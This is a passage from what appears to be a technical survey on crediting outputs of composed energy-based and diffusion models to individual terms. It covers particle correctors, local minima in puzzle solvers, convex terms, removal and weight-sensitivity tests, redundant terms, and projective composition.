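On CIFAR-10, the resulting energy model scored 3.01 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. The original diffusion model scored 2.21, and an energy network trained directly scored 6.17.

To sample from a product, they let every particle take an ordinary denoising step with the summed scores. Each particle then gets the weight

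$$G=\left(\frac{e^{-E_1(x_{\text{new}})-E_2(x_{\text{new}})}}{M(x_{\text{new}}\mid x_{\text{old}})}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the probability that the denoising step assigned to this move. The weight is high if the product favours the new point more than the denoising step did. The particles for the next step are drawn in proportion to the weights, so some get copied and others disappear. Lowering the exponent $\gamma$ makes the selection gentler and preserves more variety.

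This recovered the correct product on the two-dimensional example where ordinary denoising fails. For images, Thornton and colleagues combined a model of male faces and a model of faces with glasses. The faces they show have both attributes, but several are near-copies, and the paper gives no count of successes.

Distilled energies are attractive for attribution because they make the contrast formula usable with existing diffusion models, but the energy differences that contrasts rely on can be wrong. Thornton and colleagues warn that training on slopes can give the wrong proportions when the data form separate clusters. The slopes within two clusters don't determine their relative energy if the training data never cover the region between them. If smiling and unsmiling faces were separate clusters, the "smiling" term's slope could be right for both while its energy difference between them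 was wrong. Noise fills in the gaps, so the danger is greatest close to zero noise, where an auditor would compare finished images.

Later methods do without the energy network. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) computes the weights from the scores as the particles move. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend this from products to any function of the models' probabilities. Each of their particles carries a running log-probability under every model $j$, which they update with

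$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_j(x_t)=-\nabla\cdot v_j-(v_j-v)\cdot s_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the velocity with which model $j$ would move the particle, $v$ is its actual velocity and $s_j$ is the model's score. At the end of a run, these numbers are minus each term's energy, with the normaliser included. In principle that is just what the contrast formula needs. On two overlapping bell curves the method closely matched the exact answer with 100,000 particles per model. On images of handwritten digits, however, Mattar and Freedman had to estimate $\nabla\cdot v_j$ from ten random probes and cap the log-probabilities to avoid overflow. They judged those results by eye, so the experiment doesn't show whether the log-probabilities are accurate enough to divide credit.

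Research on these correctors continues. *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (2026) uses the same path of separately noised products and looks for sampling dynamics that keep the weights stable along it.

### When a better sampler makes things worse

A corrected sampler follows the learned scores more closely, which helps only if the scores are right. Soiffer and colleagues separate sampling error from error in the learned scores. They combined two bell curves, each stretched in a different direction, and divided by a third. In one version the target lay where training data were plentiful, while in the other it was wide in both directions, so many of its points were rare in all the training data. The table gives the distance from the correct distribution (lower is better) for scores learned from 10,000 examples and for exact scores.

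| Target | Scores | Uncorrected | 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered by training data | Learned | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Well covered by training data | Exact | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Poorly covered | Learned | 0.852 | 2.832 |
| Poorly covered | Exact | 0.638 | 0.082 |

With exact scores, the correction works in both cases. With learned scores and a poorly covered target, the correction more than triples the error, because the networks' mistakes distort the weights used to select particles. Soiffer and colleagues saw the same pattern in images of rooms. Correction helped the combined model produce a couch and a coffee table together when training included plenty of rooms with both. When such rooms were rare, the two never appeared together in the samples shown, with or without correction, and the images were badly warped.

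This matters for named terms because people often combine them to get something new. If "smiling" and "black hair" rarely occurred together in training, a strange face could come from the sampler, the scores or both, and using a better sampler isn't enough to determine which.

Even a perfect sampler with perfect scores only draws from the product distribution, which may not be what the user wanted. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* gives the example of a shape expert that makes arbitrary predictions about colour. A product with one weight per expert includes those predictions everywhere. It would then be fair to attribute a wrong colour to the shape term.

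### Local minima in summed energies

Puzzle solvers look for the lowest energy and don't need to draw from a distribution, so the noise problem matters less. Their main risk is stopping at a local minimum, a point with lower energy than everything nearby but higher energy than some point further away.

*Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (Oarga and Du, 2025) learns an energy function for a small part of a problem and reuses it across the whole problem. The clearest example is N-Queens, the puzzle of placing $N$ queens on an $N\times N$ chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A network learns which rows are valid from the rows of a single solved board. The energy of a whole board is the sum of this network's energy over all rows, columns and diagonals. Similarly, an energy function learned for one clause is applied to every clause of a logical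 formula, and one learned for a single edge is applied to every edge of a graph to be coloured.

Summing so many learned energies produces a landscape full of local minima, so Oarga and Du search it with a population of particles:

1. Start with $P$ random boards whose squares hold continuous values.
2. Give each board a weight proportional to $e^{-E}$ and redraw the population using these weights, so that low-energy boards multiply.
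3. Add noise to spread out the copies.
4. Move every board a step downhill, then repeat with less noise.

(The printed algorithm adds the gradient in step 4, which would go uphill. Their general update rule has the correct sign.)

On four-queens, ordinary denoising solved 12 of 100 boards, and four kinds of Markov chain solved between 5 and 11. The particle search solved 99 with eight particles. Eight particles use more computation than one chain, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because eight independent denoising runs, each with a 12% chance of success, would produce a solution only about 64% of the time.

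The search solved 9 of 100 full-size eight-queens boards with eight particles, 87 with 128 particles, and 97 with 1,024. The energies were the same throughout, so most of the wrong boards at eight particles were failures of the search. It would be a mistake to attribute the attacking queens on those boards to the diagonal terms.

Other failures do come from the terms. Oarga and Du note that a sum of learned energies can assign lower energy to an invalid answer than to a valid one. In 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause of a logical formula true, and each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. The composed energy solved 57 of 100 formulas with 20 variables, and 91 after further training on complete solutions. The training changed the energies but not the search, so the 34 extra solutions show that the original terms were partly at fault.

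### Convex terms

Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, argue that the shape of the terms is the real problem, and that powerful samplers only treat the symptom. They prove that unrestricted terms can leave a stable wrong minimum, using two terms on the interval from −2 to 2:

$$f_1(y)=(y^2-1)^2,\qquad f_2(y)=\alpha(y-1)^2$$

The first term has two equally good points, −1 and 1. The second prefers 1. Their sum is zero at $y=1$ and positive everywhere else, so 1 is the right answer. Setting the slope to zero, however, gives

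$$(y-1)\,\big[4y(y+1)+2\alpha\big]=0,$$

which has two more solutions whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. For $\alpha=0.1$ they are −0.053, the top of a ridge, and −0.947, a local minimum with energy 0.39. A small-step downhill search that starts anywhere to the left of the ridge ends at −0.947. That is 49% of the interval.

Suppose an auditor asks which term is responsible for the output −0.947. Compared with the right answer, 1, the first term contributes −0.011 and the second −0.379, so both terms count against −0.947. The starting point and the ridge together explain the output.

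Roketlishvili and colleagues make every term convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the term's graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is global, so the search can't get stuck in a worse one. Each term is a neural network with certain weights forced to be non-negative. The search moves downhill over boards with fractional queens, in which every row and column adds up to one, and projects back onto this set after each step. If the slope can't change too abruptly, the gap to the lowest energy shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

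The guarantee covers fractional boards, but a solver has to return whole queens. The four-queens puzzle has two mirror-image solutions. If both have the lowest energy, then by convexity every blend of them does too, including the half-and-half board with two half-queens in each row. Rounding each row of that board at random gives a solution only 2 times in 16. Roketlishvili and colleagues add a tiny random term to break such ties. The random term or the starting board then determines which solution the solver returns, so that choice can't be credited to any rule.

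They also state when rounding is safe. The margin is the lowest energy among fractional boards that round to an invalid answer, or sit on the border of doing so, minus the lowest energy overall. If the margin is positive and the search ends at an energy within that margin of the overall minimum, the rounded board is valid. A given puzzle may not have a positive margin. A fast way to build convex energies with reasonably large margins for every puzzle would solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

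The experiments bear out both the benefit and the limit. These are the percentages of valid N-Queens boards when the solver picks the lowest-energy result from several starts:

| Board | 1 start | 8 starts | 64 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 28 | 98 | 100 |
| 8×8 | 13 | 51 | 100 |
| 10×10 | 4 | 20 | 82 |

If the energy had a single lowest point and every search reached it, all starts would lead to the same board. Extra starts had a strong effect, which indicates ties for the lowest energy, unfinished searches, or both. With 64 starts, the method used 3,264 energy evaluations, compared with 205,824 for the particle search. When Roketlishvili and colleagues reran Oarga and Du's public code on eight-queens, it solved 75 of 100 boards instead of the reported 97.

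In graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes need different colours, convex terms produced 29 valid colourings out of 100 on small sparse random graphs, compared with 11 for the particle search. On complete graphs the figures were 100 and 57. Neither method solved any graph in the two hardest families.

Convexity did worse on 3-SAT, solving 66.0% of formulas from one start and 69.7% from 64 starts, well below the 91 of 100 that Oarga and Du report. The 63 extra starts added less than four percentage points, so unlucky starts are a poor explanation for the remaining failures. The terms, the relaxation to fractional values or the rounding are more likely causes.

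Roketlishvili and colleagues suggest measurements to tell such causes apart. If another downhill step would still move the board noticeably, the search hadn't finished. If the search had finished but the values are far from whole numbers, the relaxation is too loose. If the energy jumps sharply when the values are rounded, the rounding is the likely cause.

### Checks before giving credit

The easiest check is to run the model again from many independent starts. Particles from one population aren't independent, because resampling copies the best-scoring particles. In a crossword that Oarga and Du show step by step, eight particles disagreed on many letters late in the search and then all ended with the same grid.

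For a solver that is meant to find the lowest energy, the auditor should then compare the total energies of the finished, rounded answers. If any run finds a lower-energy output than the one under investigation, the terms' contributions are still correct as a comparison of energies, but the auditor should not credit the terms for the returned output, because the solver returned it only by missing a lower-energy one. If the lowest-energy answer anyone can find is wrong, the auditor should suspect the terms instead.

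This test is too strict for models meant to draw from a distribution, since a correct draw is rarely at a minimum. In the two-term example, the energy of exact draws is on average 0.5 above the minimum. For a Gaussian over the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image, the average gap would be about 6,144. It makes more sense to compare a sample's energy with the energies that a trusted sampler usually produces.

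Even that can miss the summed-score error. In the two-term example, the summed-score sampler's outputs have an average energy 0.53 above the minimum with fresh noise and 0.43 above it without, so their energies look normal even though the outputs are centred in the wrong place. To catch this, the auditor has to change the sampler while keeping the terms and weights fixed, then compare the outputs rather than their energies, for example by counting smiles in 1,000 faces from each sampler. If the count changes, the sampler causes part of the effect. If a corrected sampler gives stranger images, the learned scores may be unreliable for that combination. Two samplers that use the same scores could agree even if those scores are unreliable.

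Repeated runs can find a lower-energy output but can't prove that none exists. Sometimes a proof is possible. If each rule of a puzzle has zero energy when satisfied and positive energy otherwise, an answer with zero energy has the lowest energy possible. CRAM uses a similar test when it compares a board's energy with that of its training solutions. A proof is also possible when the terms are convex. Every whole-number board is also a fractional board, so no answer can have less energy than the lowest-energy fractional board. The slope at the point where the search stopped limits how far the lowest fractional energy can be below the energy at that point. If the returned board's energy is within a tiny tolerance of the resulting bound, the auditor can rule out a substantially better answer without more runs.

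## Removing or reweighting a term

An auditor can also test a term by dropping it, running the model again and comparing the outputs. In the two-term example, dropping A moves the lowest point from 3 to 4, where B has its minimum. Dropping B moves it to 0, which is three times as far, so by this test B matters three times as much as A.

It is easy to confuse this test with a cheaper calculation, which subtracts the term's energy from the total and leaves the output where it is. The output 3 has a total energy of 6, of which A supplies 4.5 and B supplies 1.5, so subtraction makes A look more important. But dropping a term also changes the normaliser. Write $p_{-k}$ for the model without term $k$, and angle brackets for an average over the combined model's outputs. Then

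$$\log\frac{p_{-k}(x)}{p(x)}=w_kE_k(x)-\log\big\langle e^{w_kE_k}\big\rangle,$$

and subtraction gives only the first part. At $x=3$ the full change is $4.5-6.14=-1.64$ for A and $1.5-6.69=-5.19$ for B. Outputs very near 3 become about 5 times rarer without A and 180 times rarer without B.

Comparing scores at the old output has a similar weakness. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures a training image's influence by how much removing it would change the score at noisy versions of an image the model has already generated. If we applied this idea to a sum of energies, dropping a term would change the score at the finished output by that term's slope. At 3 the two slopes are equal and opposite, so dropping either A or B would change the score by the same magnitude, and we couldn't use the comparison to distinguish them.

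Removing a term is simpler in a mixture than in a product, because dropping a component removes its outputs without changing the shape of the others' distributions. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023) use this property to delete data on request in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*. They train a separate diffusion model on each part of a dataset and weight each model's score by that model's responsibility for the current noisy image. When they instead averaged the scores of a bird model and a car model with equal weights, which is closer to a product, the images contained pieces of both birds and cars.

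### Small changes in a weight

Instead of dropping a term, we can change its weight slightly. At the lowest point $x^*$ the weighted slopes add up to zero. If $w_k$ changes, $x^*$ has to move so that they still do, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\nabla E_k(x^*)+H\,\frac{dx^*}{dw_k}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{dx^*}{dw_k}=-H^{-1}\nabla E_k(x^*).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the composed energy at $x^*$, which measures how sharply that energy curves in each direction. The formula applies only when the terms are smooth, the minimum is away from any limits on the outputs, and $H$ is invertible.

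For a model that draws outputs at random, we need the change in an average. Let $f(x)$ be anything we can measure on an output, such as 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise. Its average is $\langle f\rangle=\sum_xf(x)e^{-E(x)}/Z$. Differentiating the exponential contributes $-\langle fE_k\rangle$, and differentiating $1/Z$ contributes $+\langle f\rangle\langle E_k\rangle$. Together they are minus a covariance:

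$$\frac{d\langle f\rangle}{dw_k}=-\mathrm{Cov}(f,E_k)$$

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, prove a general version of this result under mild conditions and note that statisticians had found variants of it many times before. The result is useful in practice because the estimate needs only samples from the unchanged model, without $Z$ or any further runs.

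Suppose half of a model's faces smile, and the "smiling" term has an average energy of 1 on the smiling faces and 3 on the others. The covariance between smiling and the term's energy is −0.5, so raising the term's weight from 1 to 1.1 should raise the share of smiles by about 5 percentage points. The "black hair" term can also have a nonzero covariance with smiling if black-haired faces smile more often in the combined model's outputs. Raising its weight would then produce more smiles, even if the term contains no information about smiling.

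Both formulas therefore depend on every term in the model, because the first uses the stiffness of the summed energy and the second uses outputs that all the terms influence.

In the two-term example $H=4$ and the slopes at 3 are +3 and −3, so the sensitivities are −0.75 for A's weight and +0.75 for B's. The covariance formula gives the same numbers for the mean output, because both terms are quadratic. Removal is a weight change of −1, so we can compare what the sensitivities predict with what happens:

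| | Term A | Term B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift predicted from the sensitivity | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Actual shift on removal | +1 | −3 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never moves the minimum, so the sensitivities, each multiplied by its term's weight, must add up to zero. With two terms, they always tie in size, so the tie in the first row isn't evidence that the terms matter equally. The removal effects differ because the minimum doesn't move linearly with the weights. With weight $w_B$ on B, the minimum is at $12w_B/(1+3w_B)$. Halving $w_B$ from 1 moves it from 3 to 2.4, and removing the other half moves it from 2.4 to 0.

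Someone tuning the weights wants the sensitivities. Someone who asks whether a term was needed has to remove it.

The contrast formula also has a version for small changes in a term's weight. The derivative of $\log p(x)$ with respect to $w_k$ is $\langle E_k\rangle-E_k(x)$. When $w_k=1$, this is the contribution we got earlier by averaging over the model's own outputs.

The same mathematics applies to training data. A network's training loss is a sum with one term per training example, and settings of the network's parameters take the place of outputs. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the two formulas for this case and show that the one with $H^{-1}$ is the leading approximation to the covariance. They prefer the covariance for large networks because $H$ usually has no inverse there. A common fix is to add a small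 number to the diagonal of $H$, but this changes the answer. In the two-term example, adding 1 would turn 0.75 into 0.6. The $H$ of an image energy also has no inverse if the terms leave some combination of pixels unconstrained.

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) provide evidence that small and large changes can give different results in real diffusion models. They trained 16 models on overlapping parts of a set of 384 small images and averaged the models' noise predictions. To remove one image's influence, they dropped every model trained on it, averaged the rest and generated again from the same noise. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they ranked the training images by how much removing each one changed the picture, then checked whether the top eight included any of the eight training images that looked most similar to it.

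| Method | Pictures with an overlap, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Dropping the models | 272 |
| Retraining without the image | 283 |
| Derivative with respect to the models' weights | 838 |
| Expected by chance | 159 |

The derivative is supposed to approximate the first row, yet the two methods must have chosen different sets of top eight images for at least 566 pictures. The derivative's rankings look more intuitive, but Dai and Gifford warn that visual similarity is not ground truth for influence. They also report that the derivative accurately predicts the effects of removal, so its errors may mainly be in which images it ranks highest.

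### Redundant terms

Now add a second copy of B. *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2018) gives the formula for the mean of a product of bell curves, which is the average of their means weighted by inverse variance. Here that is

$$\frac{1\cdot0+3\cdot4+3\cdot4}{1+3+3}=\frac{24}{7}\approx3.43.$$

Removing either copy moves the output back to 3, a shift of 0.43, while removing both moves it to 0, a shift of 3.43. An auditor who removed one term at a time would find that A has the largest effect (0.57), followed by two minor terms. More copies make the error worse:

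| Copies of B | Shift on removing one | Shift on removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 3.87 |

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. On the simplest counterfactual account of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis, a longtime defender of counterfactual accounts, conceded in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that this simple version fails when causes are redundant. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference to the outcome, so on the simple account no vote was a cause.

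They solve this by testing a cause after changing some of the other causes. If five of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the other six votes would have been decisive. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes that makes it decisive. Here $N$ is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

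We can apply this measure to the two copies of B by asking why the output is above 2. Removing one copy leaves the output at 3, so neither copy is decisive until the other is gone, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If we ask why the output is above 3.2, each copy has a responsibility of 1, because removing either one drops the output below 3.2. The measure applies only to yes-or-no questions, and its value depends on which question we ask.

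Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments on the parts of neural networks systematically miss redundant causes, but concedes that effects in these networks are often additive, so each part still has a measurable effect alone. The copies of B fall between being completely hidden and having additive effects, because a careful test would detect the 0.43.

Removing a puzzle rule can leave the answer unchanged if the remaining rules still force it. In the small Sudoku from earlier, the top left corner must still be a 4 even if we drop both rules that directly exclude a 2 there, because a 2 would leave the second cell of the bottom row with no possible digit.

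Dai and Gifford found that 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever single source of training data they removed, and they call these pictures unattributable. But they didn't remove several sources together, so the result shows only that no single source was necessary, just as no single vote is necessary in an 11–0 election.

Removing sets of terms is the obvious answer, but the number of sets grows quickly. Twenty terms have 190 pairs and over a million subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, and also running the test in reverse by adding a component where it was absent. Starting from A alone, one copy of B moves the output from 0 to 3, which no single removal from the full model would reveal. The second copy then adds only 0.43, so the credit depends on the order of adding. (Shapley values, which come later, average over the orders.)

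### Designing a removal test

The auditor must first decide whether the remaining terms may adapt. Suppose we drop A and then retrain B on the original data, whose average is 3. B's centre moves from 4 to 3, so the output doesn't change and removing A has no measured effect. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) reports removals followed by retraining for classifiers that combine several frozen experts. In one group of experts, each removal lowered a score whose maximum is 1 by only 0.003 to 0.010. According to the paper, such effects measure how well the rest of the model adapts and don't establish redundancy or additive contributions. An auditor explaining an existing output should keep the other terms fixed.

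When a term is removed, the weights of the remaining terms should normally stay the same. Dai and Gifford's re-averaging raises the weight of every remaining model. This doesn't move the minimum of the remaining energy, but it narrows the distribution, so some of the change in the samples comes from the new weights.

Using the same random seed in both runs keeps the starting noise and later random kicks the same, so the comparison shows how removing the term affects one image, such as whether a face would still have smiled. Averaging over many seeds shows how the term affects the model's outputs in general. With a fixed seed, some images are so sensitive that any small disturbance produces a different picture. A control run, such as one that changes the term's weight by a thousandth, can help identify these cases. If the control changes the image as much as removing the term does, that seed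 provides little evidence about the term's effect.

Fixed seeds also reduce noise in averages. With 100 independent outputs from each model, the measured effect of removing A in the two-term example has a standard error of 0.076. If each seed lands at the same relative position in both bell curves, the standard error of the paired differences is 0.008. Independent runs would need about 100 times as many outputs to match that. Real samplers won't pair outputs this closely, so the noise reduction will be smaller.

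Suppose 80% of 1,000 independently generated faces smile when the term is included, and 60% of another 1,000 smile when it is removed. The drop is 20 points, give or take 4. An auditor who tests 20 terms at the usual 95% level should expect about one false alarm if none of them has an effect. A finding of no effect should also come with an error bar, since a test with 50 faces can easily miss a 10-point drop.

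Removing a term can leave an energy that defines no probability distribution. For example, the negation $E_B-0.5E_A$ has its minimum at $x=4.8$, but removing B leaves $-x^2/4$, which falls without limit in both directions. The model is defined only while B's weight is above 1/6. An accurate report would say that the model is undefined without B, and might add the effect of a smaller reduction in B's weight.

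Replacing a term is often better than deleting it. A "smiling" model trained on smiling faces has also learned what faces look like, so deleting it somewhat weakens the constraint that the output look like a face. Replacing it with a model of faces in general removes only the preference for smiles. *Multimodal Generative Models* uses a similar approach to combine evidence from several types of data, with a "prior expert" that stays in the product whichever other experts are missing.

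A model can also remain valid after a term is removed and still produce outputs unlike its training data, where its scores are unreliable. Soiffer and colleagues found that when they trained a separate diffusion model for each condition, couches often dominated the combined images. Removing the coffee-table term from such a model might change little, but that wouldn't show that the term had learned nothing about coffee tables. Running the coffee-table term without the couch term would be a better test.

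**Reusing old samples** avoids running the model again. We can estimate what the model would do without term $k$ by giving each existing sample the weight $e^{w_kE_k(x)}$ and taking weighted averages. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* for small changes to one factor of a statistical model. They warn that it becomes unreliable when a few samples get most of the weight, and their software checks for this.

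In the two-term example, reweighting 10,000 samples to halve A's weight gives an effective sample size of about 4,200, while reweighting them to remove A gives about 23. Removing B gives weights with infinite variance, because the samples cluster around 3 and rarely fall near 0, where the new model's outputs lie. Reweighting is fine for checking sensitivity to a term's weight, but removing a term entirely usually requires a new sampling run.

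### Tests against known causes

No published study seems to have checked per-term credit directly against known causes in a composed energy or diffusion model. The closest work credits training data instead. Dai and Gifford compare removal with retraining, but both are counterfactual methods, and there is no independent record of which images mattered. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) comes closer to having one. It uses generated images that combine a known object with a known artistic style, and tries to trace each to the right training images. Its method was over 90% accurate in one version of the task, where older methods failed completely. In another version, the older methods did fairly well on style but failed on objects, which suggests that a method can credit one part of a combination correctly and still miss the other.

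Mueller recommends building toy models with planted redundant causes, and composed energies are well suited to this. A researcher could add known numbers of duplicate terms and terms that do nothing to a sum, then count how many of each a credit method identifies. On the line with two copies of B, a method should give the copies' joint value of 3.43, not only their individual values of 0.43.

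## Testing whether combined image models interfere

Adding a second term can change the effect of the first. Researchers can measure this in image models by using a classifier to check each attribute of a generated image separately. For example, if objects appear in the requested place less often when a "colour" term is added to a "position" term, the two terms interfere.

### Position and colour

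Du and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2020. They rendered small scenes in a physics simulator, each with a central sphere, cylinder or box of varying size, colour and position. They trained separate energy models on position and colour, and used a classifier to judge the generated images. The classifier got 99.3% of positions and 99.9% of colours right on rendered test scenes, so its mistakes should have little effect on the results.

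| Terms in the model | Position correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 98.4% | 20.1% |
| Colour | 12.8% | 99.7% |
| Position and colour | 80.1% | 81.25% |
| Position and not colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |
| Colour and not position | 3.3% | 97.1% |

The third row shows the full model, and each of the first two rows shows it with one term removed. Removing the colour term lowers colour accuracy by 61 points, so the term clearly matters. But removing it also raises position accuracy by 18 points, and removing the position term raises colour accuracy by 18 points. The standard errors are about one point, so these changes aren't due to chance. The table doesn't show how often one image got both attributes right, but the share must lie between 61% and 80%.

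The experiment doesn't distinguish between the possible causes. Each model learned from whole scenes, so its energy may also depend on attributes it isn't named for. Or the sampler may have stopped before it found images with low energy under both terms.

In the last two rows, the negated term has a weight of only 0.01. Subtracting the colour term at that weight cut the frequency of the unwanted colour from 20.1% to 9.6% and lowered position accuracy by 11 points, so a small weight can have a large effect. The effect also isn't proportional to the weight. A weight of −0.01 divided the odds of the colour by 2.4, while a weight of +1 multiplied them by only 17. If the log odds had changed in proportion to the weight, a weight of +1 would have made the colour practically certain.

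In a related test, Du and colleagues asked for one position and negated four colours. The images showed a fifth colour 98.2% of the time, although the model contained no term for it. An auditor trying to explain that colour would find only the four terms that excluded other colours.

Another experiment shows interference even when the original term is fixed. Du and colleagues trained a position term, froze it, trained a shape term alongside it, froze both, and then trained a colour term. Position accuracy fell from 90.1% with the position term alone to 81.3% with shape added and 78.1% with colour as well.

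A term can pass a test for the property it is named after and still interfere with other terms. To test a position term, Du and colleagues gave it an image and searched a 20-by-20 grid of positions for the one with the lowest energy. The average error was 2.9 on familiar kinds of objects and 4.1 on objects in new colours. For an ordinary image network trained for the same task, the error rose from 3.6 to 20.0. So the term responds mainly to position, though its error rose to 6.9 on objects of twice the usual size.

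### Dividing out what the terms share

One source of interference is easy to see. A position model and a colour model have both learned what scenes look like in general, and a plain sum of their energies counts this twice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, divide it out. For concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ they use

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\;p(x)\prod_i\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)},$$

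where $p(x)$ is a model of images in general. Each concept's term is now a ratio, which measures how much more probable an image becomes once the concept applies. In a diffusion model, the sampler adds up the corresponding differences between noise predictions with and without each concept.

The formula assumes that the concepts are conditionally independent given the image, meaning that once we have the image, learning that it satisfies one concept gives us no further information about whether it satisfies another. This assumption holds almost automatically for plainly visible attributes. Smiles and black hair may be correlated in the population, but anyone who can see a face already knows whether it has each of them.

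Liu and colleagues tested the method with one, two and three concepts, generating 5,000 images each time and counting an image as a success only if a classifier found every requested concept. The position and relation tests used CLEVR scenes, which are rendered images of simple solid objects. For rough comparison, the figures in brackets show the success rate we would expect if each concept succeeded independently and as often as it does alone.

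| Concepts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 86.4% | 59.2% (74.7%) | 31.4% (64.5%) |
| Relations between objects | 60.4% | 21.8% (36.5%) | 2.8% (22.0%) |
| Smile, glasses, gender | 99.3% | 92.7% (98.5%) | 68.9% (97.8%) |

Every combination falls short of the yardstick, and combinations of three concepts fall much further short than combinations of two. The summed-score error probably accounts for some of the shortfall, since these images came from ordinary denoising.

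The failures with text prompts are more informative about credit. Combining a bird with a flower produced an object with the bird's shape and the flower's colours, and combining a dog with a sofa produced a sofa covered in dog fur. Liu and colleagues say this usually happens when both objects belong in the centre of the image. Adding "a dog" to "the sky" produced a cloud shaped like a dog. When the same underlying model received both in a single prompt, it drew a dog under the sky. Both terms shaped the same pixels of the cloud, so no part of it can be credited to "a dog" alone.

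### Why two one-object models don't make two objects

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, examine when such combinations should work. Suppose one model has learned from scenes with a single object in the lower left corner, another has learned from scenes with a single object in the upper right, and we want a scene with both objects.

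The simple product of the two models can't provide it. A scene with two objects has zero probability under each model, so it has zero probability under their product. Liu and colleagues' formula, which Bradley and colleagues call the Bayes composition, has the same problem. It is supposed to give the distribution of scenes that meet both conditions, but no scene in the training data meets both, so there is no such distribution to recover. (Real networks never assign exactly zero, so a sampler will still return something.)

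An example with two variables shows what goes wrong. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first place contains an object and 0 if not, and define $x_2$ the same way for the second place. Both can also take values in between. Models 1 and 2 are bell curves with variance 1, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. We want the output (1, 1). The table gives the most probable output for three ways of combining the models, and each part's contribution when we compare (1, 1) with the empty scene (0, 0).

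| Background in the formula | Most probable output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple product) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Average of the two models (Bayes) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve centred at (0, 0) | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Bradley and colleagues show that with $n$ places instead of two, the Bayes composition puts $1/n$ of an object in each place, while composing with the empty background puts a whole object in each. The two models are identical in all three rows. Relative to an empty scene, model 1 has the energy $\tfrac12-x_1$, which is lower when there is an object in the first place and doesn't depend on the second. Relative to the average of the two models, its energy is no lower for two objects than for none.

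### When each term controls its own part of the image

To say what a correct combination would be, Bradley and colleagues require the user to name the aspect of the image that each model should control. A function $\Pi_i$ extracts that aspect, for example by cutting out the pixels around the lower left corner. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every model $i$,

$$\Pi_i(x)\text{ has the same distribution under }\hat p\text{ as under }p_i.$$

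The lower left corner should look as it does in the first model's images, and the upper right corner as it does in the second's. The definition allows scenes that no single model has produced, but it doesn't guarantee that a projective composition exists or is unique.

A condition called Factorized Conditionals makes sure that one exists. It requires us to be able to divide the pixels into separate patches $M_1,\dots,M_k$, one for each model, and a remainder $M_b$, such that

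$$p_i(x)=p_i(x_{M_i})\,p_b(x_{\text{outside }M_i}),\qquad p_b(x)=p_b(x_{M_b})\prod_i p_b(x_{M_i}).$$

Here $p_b$ is a background distribution that all the models share. The first equation means that you can sample from model $i$ by drawing a background image and pasting something into patch $M_i$. The second means that the patches are independent under $p_b$.

Bradley and colleagues prove that under this condition, combining the models as $p_b\prod_i(p_i/p_b)$ gives a projective composition. In the ratio $p_i/p_b$, everything outside the patch cancels:

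$$\frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}=\frac{p_i(x_{M_i})}{p_b(x_{M_i})}$$

Multiplying $p_b$ by this ratio replaces the background's version of the patch with model $i$'s version. After doing this for every model we have

$$\hat p(x)=p_b(x_{M_b})\prod_i p_i(x_{M_i}),$$

which already sums to one, so the joint normaliser is exactly 1. In the earlier example on a line, a tiny joint normaliser registered the clash between the terms, and here there is no clash to register.

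Ordinary denoising also samples from this distribution correctly. Noise affects each pixel separately, so the noisy versions of the models divide into the same independent patches, and adding their scores gives the correct score at every noise level.

This is the best case for per-term credit. The energy of term $i$, measured against the background, depends only on its own patch, so its contribution to any comparison does too. Removing the term returns that patch to the background and leaves the distribution of every other patch unchanged, whichever other terms are present. The object in the lower left corner is therefore due to the first term, regardless of the convention for assigning credit or the order in which terms are removed.

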